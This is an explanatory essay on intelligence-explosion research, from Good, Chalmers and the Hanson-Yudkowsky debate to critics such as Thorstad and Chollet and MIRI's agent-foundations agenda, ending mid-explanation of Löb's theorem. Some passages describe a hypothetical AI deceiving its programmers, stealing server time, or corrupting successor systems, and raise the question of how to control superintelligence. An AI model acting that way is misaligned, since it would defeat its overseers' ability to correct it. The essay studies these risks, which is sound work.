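# Research on superintelligence and the intelligence explosion, and criticism of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

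## What an intelligence explosion is and who has studied it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI. Building AI systems is intellectual work, so systems that are good at intellectual work can help build better ones, which can then help even more. Researchers disagree about whether this feedback loop would speed up progress or weaken, how far it could go, and whether people could keep control of the resulting systems. Statisticians, philosophers, mathematicians and economists have studied the idea since the 1960s, and AI companies now study it too.

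### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good named the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

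The argument takes up about a paragraph of the paper, which grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Most of the paper is a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that people would teach partly by reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, spending twice as much would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one, but he gave no calculation for this. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that forecast failed.

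An explosion does not "unquestionably" follow from Good's argument, because the gains could shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, yet the series levels off about 21% above its starting point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input limits the process. Much of the later research examines whether successive gains shrink in this way.

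### Terms

Most later writers use the term *superintelligence* instead of Good's "ultraintelligent machine" to mean an AI system much better than the best humans in practically every intellectual field. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It may be fast or slow, and sudden or gradual.

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help develop better AI systems, which in turn contribute more. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively trace the phrase to the 2001 writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky meant self-improvement that increases a system's ability to improve, not only its skill at a task. Some authors now apply the phrase to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes most technologies in history, while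 others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated the process. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where they do none, as well as cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. This broad sense is the most useful for research because it doesn't assume how much of the work is automated or whether the gains will last.

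A *software intelligence explosion* comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, without more computer chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two reasons for focusing on this kind in the near term. AI systems are rapidly getting better at the work that produces software advances, and a company can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

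### Different meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Authors define "intelligence explosion" in different ways. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Cunningham and colleagues mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The second definition describes the behaviour of an equation. If capability doubles in one year, again in the next six months, then in three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Mathematicians call the end point a singularity. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers expect their equation to stop matching reality before the singularity, and claim only that it may fit well over a large range of capability until then.

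A third usage falls between these. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, speaks of a software-driven intelligence explosion when the feedback loop is strong enough to go on accelerating AI progress with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues have a separate name for this condition, *self-sustaining acceleration*, and do not count it as an explosion. Three imaginary courses of events separate the definitions:

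| Course of events, with chips and human researchers constant | Chan and colleagues | Tadepalli | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes research ten times faster, and the pace then stays level | Explosion | No explosion | No explosion |
| The growth rate of AI capability itself rises by 5% a year | No explosion for decades | Explosion | No explosion |
| Each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before | Explosion | Explosion | Explosion |

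The first course would radically change society, since a year's worth of today's progress would arrive about every five weeks, but it fails two of the three tests. The second passes Tadepalli's test, although people might not notice it for some time. It also belongs to a class of growth that Ord highlights, which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether an "intelligence explosion" is likely while expecting much the same future. For most practical purposes, Chan and colleagues' sense of the term is the relevant one, because laws, institutions and safety work have to keep up with the pace of change, whatever the shape of the curve.

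### From the Singularity Institute to the AI companies

Ord points to early mathematical models of an intelligence explosion by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil around the turn of the century. Solomonoff and Moravec asked what would happen if AI systems did the work of improving computer hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the trend in computer hardware and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

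The first organisation devoted to the subject was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, on 27 July according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology by outsiders. MIRI describes the original goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute turned most of its research to what people now call *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The institute called this "Friendly AI". In its tax filings, the institute gave its purpose until 2006 as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and from 2007 as developing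 "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and building a research community around it.

For some years the institute put much of its effort into outreach. It held the first of its annual Singularity Summits at Stanford University in May 2006. In November and December 2008 Yudkowsky debated the speed of takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog, and in February 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI from which the institute recruited many of its visiting fellows. Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011 and moved the organisation towards research. The institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012 and handed the Summit to Singularity University a month later. It took its present name on 30 January 2013. Muehlhauser (2013) explained in *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute"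 (MIRI)* that the name changed partly because of confusion over the old one and partly because the institute was turning to more technical work. In April 2013 he announced that MIRI would do less public outreach and more mathematics. The technical agenda that followed concerned idealised agents, and the institute moved to policy work a decade later.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* appeared in 2014. According to the Oxford Martin School's (2014) summary, it argues that the fate of many kinds of animal now depends more on people than on the animals themselves, and that humanity's fate would depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. People have the advantage of moving first, and the book's central question is whether they can use it to set initial conditions that make an intelligence explosion survivable. Bostrom's 1998 paper was about when superintelligence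 would arrive, but by 2014 his main concern was how to control it.

Cunningham and colleagues date the economics literature on the subject from 2017, when Philippe Aghion and colleagues derived the conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or explode. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an early formal model of takeoff centered on computing power. Forecasters and evaluators have a more immediate interest in the subject. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, studies recursive self-improvement to predict how capable future systems will be and whether the already rapid growth in capabilities will speed up.

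*Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, as now racing to automate AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Their group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. The group judges that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

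### Three research questions

Writing on the intelligence explosion often confuses three questions that need different evidence. One is whether AI progress will accelerate at all once AI systems do much of the research. That depends on whether the growing supply of AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. Historical data on how much research effort past gains required are direct evidence on this question, and growth models use such data to derive a condition for acceleration. Controlled tests and measurements inside companies show how much of the research AI systems can do.

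How fast an acceleration would be and how far it would go are separate questions from whether it would happen. A loop strong enough to accelerate might still run out after a threefold gain. Much depends on what Ord calls the generation time, the time one cycle takes from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that workarounds exist but may help only a little. Shortages of computing power or data, and tasks that are hard to automate, could also slow or stop the process. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the evidence consists of models, engineering facts about each stage of the cycle, analogies with other episodes of rapid growth, and forecasters' judgement.

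Growth data are of almost no use for the problem of keeping a self-improving system aligned. A proof that a certain kind of agent will keep its goals when it rewrites itself holds however long the rewriting takes, and a flaw that passes from each system to its successor does harm at any speed. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. Mathematical work on ideal agents is relevant to this problem, as are experiments on whether real systems follow instructions and submit to oversight. Speed still matters in practice, because a slower process gives people more time to find and correct a flaw.

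In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an early plan for the field, Muehlhauser (2012) listed 25 strategic questions and invited readers to pick out the easy ones. A few concern the dynamics of AI progress, including which methods can predict technological development, how to build microeconomic models of self-improving systems and of emulated human brains, how "hard" (abrupt) a takeoff will be, and how much it depends on slow experiments in the physical world. Muehlhauser did not list whether a takeoff would happen as a separate question. Other questions concern safety, such as how difficult Friendly AI is to create and whether an AI that only answers questions could be both safe and feasible. Most of the rest deal with strategy in the ordinary sense, including arms races, secrecy, fundraising, recruitment, and relations with governments.

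In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser proposed that someone list concrete ways an AI able to outperform humans in any cognitive job might gain influence over world affairs, and they specified who should do the work. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* came out of a January 2015 workshop on futures with many powerful AI systems instead of one. It marks the projects that were concrete enough for someone to start on.

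The most complete plan was *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wrote in 2015 for researchers who might apply for its grants. It draws on both Muehlhauser's list and MIRI's technical agenda but covers their subjects separately. Its twelve pages on long-term research priorities include goal stability, containment and human control. Forecasting has its own four-page chapter, with less than a page on takeoff. *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* (Dewey, 2015) similarly divides the field into technical foresight, strategy and system design, and places all study of what superintelligent machines might be like under technical foresight.

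The balance of these plans reflects what people could study at the time. They could work on mathematical problems about ideal agents without data, but there was hardly any data on the speed of AI-driven research. Ord's earliest example of AI partly automating AI research, a system that found better methods for training neural networks, dates from 2016. None of Muehlhauser's 25 questions is about how to measure AI's contribution to AI research, which Chan and colleagues now put at the top of their requests to policymakers.

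## Philosophical arguments for and against rapid self-improvement

Good left several steps of the argument unstated. Ord points out one of them, the assumption that designing a better machine can be done repeatedly. Academic philosophers mostly ignored the argument for decades. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, took it up after speaking at the 2009 Singularity Summit and supplied the missing steps so that opponents could see which ones they had to deny.

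### Good's argument in numbered premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
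2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist within centuries.

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers kept the definition narrow on purpose, because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be almost empty.

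Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who have foresight should be able to produce it too. Most of the older philosophical opposition to AI, from Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose and John Searle among others, targeted this premise. Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods, such as having children or simulating a human brain ever more accurately, produce human-level intelligence but offer no obvious way to go further. Programming and machine learning do offer one, because engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm once it works.

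The third premise comes from Good, and the argument depends on it most. Suppose the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as the humans who designed it, and that a system δ times as intelligent as another can design machines δ times as intelligent as any the other could design. Then the second machine reaches δ² times the human level, the third δ³, and the *n*th δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as those humans. This reasoning assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

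The thesis could fail because intelligence has an upper limit near the human level, because humans happen to be just below the level at which designers can create something more intelligent than themselves, or because returns diminish, as in Chalmers's example of halving gains in the previous section. In his short case for the thesis, Chalmers expected a 10% gain in design-related abilities to produce breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He pointed out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person would design nothing of importance.

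Thorstad (2024) makes two objections to the Turing example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, but the thesis has to hold through many rounds of improvement. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis as an assumption with little support. In his reply to 26 commentaries on his original paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the thesis.

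Chalmers thought motivation was a more likely obstacle than diminishing returns. People might decide against building such machines, or the machines might see no advantage in creating successors. By contrast, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* that an AI that designs AI better than people do may have a reason to improve itself whatever its other goals, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

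### One project or a whole economy

Chalmers's premises cover a line of machines, each designing the next, but not the firms, suppliers and rivals around them. Two years earlier, Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the role of these outside groups in blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities.

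Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve one another in private until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He wrote that tools do improve one another, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy by much.

Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help a team build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Few people have been so far ahead with such a general technology. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson's explanation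 was that a useful tool takes a few key insights plus "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. He argued that an AI project would also depend on such a community, so it could not pull far ahead of the rest of the economy.

Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage, where early wins make later wins easier, together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea, and saw no reason for AIs to have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

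However, better tools did not change the brains of Engelbart's engineers, whereas an AI that rewrites its own software changes the designer itself. Engelbart's case is therefore decent evidence about research that machines partly automate, but weak evidence about research they do almost entirely by themselves.

The two men disagreed more about how concentrated the growth would be than about how fast it would be. Hanson had already modelled an economy staffed by computer emulations of human brains and concluded that it might double in size every month to every year, but he doubted that one small team would own the growth. He argued that the best competitor pulls far ahead when quality depends on a few crucial design choices instead of many small ones, little information leaks out, and rivals share few standards. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other, while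 farming and industry produced much less unequal results, which Hanson attributed mainly to knowledge of them leaking. In 2008 the two had to argue about these properties of an industry largely by analogy.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a research problem. He proposed that the quantity that matters is the return on *cognitive reinvestment*, which is how much more thinking power a system gains by using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

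He introduced it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows without levelling off if *k* is above one. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. A barely self-sustaining loop can therefore be manageable or catastrophic, depending on how long each cycle takes.

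The reactor also illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint about arguments from history. Fermi understood uranium atoms, so he could predict which layer of bricks would make the pile go critical. Someone who had only extended the graph of past neutron counts would have had no warning. Yudkowsky wanted theories of AI progress to start from underlying causes too, rather than from past episodes that look similar.

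In the case Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below one. Most search problems are exponentially hard, so an amount of work *w* improves the system by only log(*w*), and reinvesting the gain yields log(*w* + log(*w*)). Starting with *w* = 1,000 and using natural logarithms, the successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the process ends almost immediately. In "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above one. AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries and grows steadily, and growth speeds up gradually. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above one and the cycle is short, because the AI can rewrite its software or buy (or steal) time on existing servers without waiting for a new chip factory.

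Yudkowsky's main evidence for an intelligence explosion came from human evolution. The evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. Yudkowsky also argued that because brains use a lot of energy, natural selection should favor the size at which the benefit of a little more brain no longer outweighs the extra energy it uses. That size kept rising over the last few million years, from which he concluded that extra brain had become more valuable as the brain's "software" improved.

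The growth of hominid brains counts against the idea that intelligence had already hit steeply diminishing returns before humans appeared, but it is much weaker evidence about machines. Natural selection favored traits that helped hominids leave descendants, often in competition with one another, and did not select for an ability to design brains. Improved diets may also have made large brains easier to sustain, which would produce the same fossils.

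Yudkowsky also cited Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the record of chess programs as evidence, but both can be used to argue for either side. In 1996 he had argued directly from the hardware trend that if computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers run on the computers, then each doubling takes half as long as the one before. He later dropped this argument, which assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. That has not been true of chips.

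Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, which is consistent with the argument that self-improvement would fizzle out. Yet Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people coordinating online under four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that adding more minds is a poor substitute for a better mind.

Yudkowsky's report ends by proposing that each side write down its curve for the returns on cognitive investment and say which curves it thinks history has already ruled out. Someone who expects self-improvement to fizzle out would have to fit a logarithmic curve to human evolution, and someone who expects an explosion would have to explain why the world economy has grown at a fairly even pace for decades. Yudkowsky did not expect the exercise to show when an explosion would happen. It lacked a common unit, since nobody knows how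 to convert a million years of natural selection into hours of research.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the rate of growth proposed afterwards. He points out how steep the proposed curves are. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Fast growth also often levels off. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to an infinite number of people in 2026.

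Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would be rapid, partly because good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, which leaves the fish that are hardest to catch. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad holds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI systems doing research would face it too, even if they read faster and remembered more than people do.

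The best reply to the argument from falling research productivity is that growth can still accelerate if research effort rises faster than productivity falls. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going for 43 years by increasing research effort about eighteenfold, while the number of transistors per chip doubled some twenty times. If the chips themselves had done the research, effort could have grown far faster than the problem got harder.

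In the online discussion of Riley Harris's *Summary Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a commenter cited economic models in which growth accelerates despite strongly diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most useful work and that output can buy more AI workers. Another commenter defended Thorstad, fairly noting that his paper offers diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt and not as a decisive one. Still, the argument from economic models shifts the question from whether ideas get harder to find to whether they get harder faster than the AI workforce grows.

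Simple arithmetic illustrates Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and one-tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. One commenter on Harris's summary objected that the inputs to AI research can replace one another, since a team that is short of data can write algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the disagreement in economists' terms, as a question of whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are complements, even a million brilliant AI researchers will have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

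Nobody can answer that question by reasoning alone. Still, Thorstad's own example allows for a tenfold speed-up, which in AI research would be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

The physical limits he cites are also real. The smallest transistors were only about ten times the width of an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Such limits cap the process, but we can infer little from them about how high the cap is. Chalmers saw no reason to think that evolution had stopped just short of the greatest intelligence physics allows, and better algorithms can run on existing chips.

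Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) make the most general reply in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separate a strong hypothesis about growth from a weak one, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it and avoids much of the criticism. This weakens Thorstad's remaining point, that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, because the claim that research will go several times faster once machines do most of it is much less extraordinary than the claim that intelligence will grow a thousandfold in a year and a half.

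Readers quickly found a weakness in their model, which treats the number of AI researchers as proportional to the available computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. One reader objected that copies of a single system are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. The reply was that copies of an excellent engineer can retrain and come up with new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies would help, but said that a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all of that engineer's blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Both effects are plausible, and argument alone cannot settle their relative size.

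### Whether intelligence depends on its situation

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning software, disputed the idea of intelligence behind Good's argument. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that there is no general intelligence to amplify. In his view, a mind solves the problems of a particular body, upbringing and culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. Yudkowsky responded almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

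Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world does. He used Laplace's rule of succession, from probability theory, as an example. Under this rule, the probability of heads on the next toss after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). This is one half before any tosses and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails.

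The rule learns the bias of any coin and loses very little if the coin is fair. If heads and tails strictly alternate, however, it will never detect the pattern, as a person would. Yudkowsky was therefore right that methods can be more or less general in a world with patterns, even if none is best in every conceivable world.

Chollet has a better argument, based on outstanding people. He wrote that if raw intelligence gave power over circumstances, people with exceptional IQs would solve the great open problems and run the world, and that they mostly do not. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have the same design and nearly the same size, so we can learn little from their differences about what other designs could do. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, which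 no human could have done alone.

Go is a favourable case, however, because a computer can play millions of perfectly realistic practice games. The three days also followed decades of hardware development and years of work on the algorithm. AI research falls somewhere between Go and the experimental sciences, since a computer can check whether code works but a large training experiment still has to run its full length.

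Chollet also argued that civilisation has long been improving itself at a roughly linear pace, and that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, which refutes the claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially. But he broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a linear pace. He blamed badly run institutions without giving evidence, and ideas getting harder to find would also explain the linear pace.

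He estimated that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI progress only fiftyfold, because experiments would be a bottleneck. Processors a thousand times faster would speed it up fivefold at most if the researchers stayed the same. These are guesses, but Chollet's claim implies that the much faster researchers would barely speed up progress, which is hard to believe.

### Whether only the whole economy improves itself

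Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, shares Hanson's starting point and takes it further. Machines have always helped to build better machines. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observed in 2010 that Intel designs its chips on computers containing its earlier chips, yet its growth had slowed as the company got larger. Vinding argues that software engineers are one input among many. With a million times as many of them, hardware production and energy would soon become the constraint, and many machines already run at 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics permits. He concludes that the entire economy improves itself, so whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can.

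Yudkowsky's 2013 report contains the best answer to Naam. People have made all their gains from farming, science and computers with the same brains, because nobody could reinvest the proceeds in larger or faster ones. The loop in Naam's Intel example always ran through human engineers who thought no faster than their predecessors. Full automation of research would remove that fixed component.

Vinding's point about hardware and energy still holds, but it applies to a later stage. A company can improve the software on the chips it already owns, and needs the wider economy only when it wants more chips. His argument gives good reason to expect a software explosion to run into limits, but little reason to think one could not begin.

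### From intelligence to measurable quantities

Philosophical arguments showed that an intelligence explosion does not follow automatically from Good's argument, and that neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor the existence of physical limits somewhere rules one out. They could not establish whether the proportionality thesis is true, partly because intelligence has no agreed scale.

Chalmers himself noticed that for almost any scale on which the argument succeeds, there is another on which it fails. If four machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on a test, each scores twice as high as the one before, as an explosion requires. If the test instead reported the base-10 logarithms of those scores, the same machines would score 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 2.9, and the proportional gains would shrink from 15% to 13% to 12%.

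The same problem affects Thorstad's last reason for doubt, that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The chess rating scale is logarithmic by design, with a 400-point difference corresponding to odds of ten to one. A program that gains a steady number of points a year is therefore improving exponentially when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad makes a stronger point about transistors. The number on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he asks what it could mean for computers to have become 33 million times more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds can be ranked on a single scale.

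Chalmers avoided this problem by dropping the word "intelligence". His argument works for any ability where an increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it, and he suggested programming as an example. Economists and AI researchers have since made a similar move using measurable quantities, mainly *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how little computation an AI system needs to reach a given level of capability. The proportionality thesis then becomes the numerical question of whether efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort on algorithms doubles. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes self-improvement as having moved from philosophical speculation to an active research priority, with benchmarks for how well AI systems do machine-learning research.

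Measuring efficiency addresses only half of what Chalmers asked. His argument also requires that, as the self-amplifying ability increases, so do abilities people care about for other reasons, such as doing science, waging war or making peace. He thought this likely for science and far less obvious for wisdom or happiness.

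## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theory of self-improving agents

A machine that became better at science might not keep the goals its designers gave it. MIRI's researchers treated this as a mathematical problem, asking how an ideal agent could rewrite itself many times and still pursue its original goals. They called this field *agent foundations*.

### Why MIRI wanted proofs

Small risks add up over many rewrites. Suppose an AI system rewrites itself a thousand times, and each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of leaving its goals intact. The chance that the goals survive all thousand rewrites is about 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, each rewrite would need about a 99.999% chance of leaving the goals intact. Testers would need to observe about 300,000 rewrites without a failure to be 95% confident that the system was that reliable.

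Tests can also miss what a system will do outside them. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which set out MIRI's research plan, cited a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) meant to produce an oscillator. The algorithm found a design that used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this design in a simulation that contained only the parts the engineers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a superintelligent system to find far stranger options, so they wanted both test results and a formal explanation of why it should behave well.

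Such an explanation needs an exact description of the problem and an account of why a particular system solves it. Researchers could not explain why a system worked before it existed, but they could start describing the problem. Soares and Fallenstein compared this to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but programmers need the idea of it to understand why their shortcuts work. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to MIRI's project, since chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning, and general intelligence has neither.

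Soares and Fallenstein expected AI systems to do much of the later research, so they chose problems that people could not safely hand over to those systems. An AI system that was good at engineering could contribute to computer vision even if its own vision were poor. But if it had an incentive to deceive its programmers, they could not rely on its research into removing that incentive.

### The 2014 agenda

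The largest of the agenda's three parts, reliable agent design, was about building a system that dependably pursues whatever goals it has. It covered how an agent can model a world that contains itself (the origin of MIRI's later work on embedded agency) and how it should choose when others can predict its choice (the origin of functional decision theory). It also covered how an agent can reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out and about agents smarter than itself.

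Even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, raises problems here. The programmers might define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a quantum model of physics in which atoms are no longer basic objects, it needs some way to identify diamond in the new model.

Another part of the agenda, value specification, concerned choosing the right goals. A system could be clever enough to work out what its programmers meant and still have no motive to do it. Similarly, people know that sex evolved for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible that anyone could write out human intentions in full, so they proposed that systems learn values from examples. But if the examples show happy people labelled "good", the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions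 are good, and a system could satisfy that rule by building smiling dolls. The two therefore wanted systems that notice when the examples leave a question open and ask about it.

The remaining part was error tolerance. Programmers will make mistakes in a system's design and goals, so they need the system to let them correct it.

### Reasoning about a smarter successor

An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot work out what the successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already have all the successor's answers, and the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this limit the Vingean principle in 2013, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human agents. The agent must therefore check its successor by more abstract reasoning, which MIRI calls *Vingean reflection*.

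People do something similar when they bet on a chess grandmaster against a beginner. They can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but they know the grandmaster wants to win and is good at it. MIRI wanted grounds for trust that were equally abstract but also close to certain, because small risks accumulate.

Engineers already use formal proof for software such as autopilots, so it was a natural place to start. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes an earlier proposal of this kind, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" of 2003, which rewrites any part of its own code once it finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. An agent that acts only on proofs could in principle build a successor that does the same, and that successor could build another, without end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is an obstacle to building such a chain.

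### The Löbian obstacle

Let T be a formal theory, which is a set of axioms with rules for deducing theorems from them, and suppose T includes basic arithmetic. Arithmetic can encode facts about proofs, so "T proves φ" is itself a sentence that T can reason about. Löb's theorem is the following:

*If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.*

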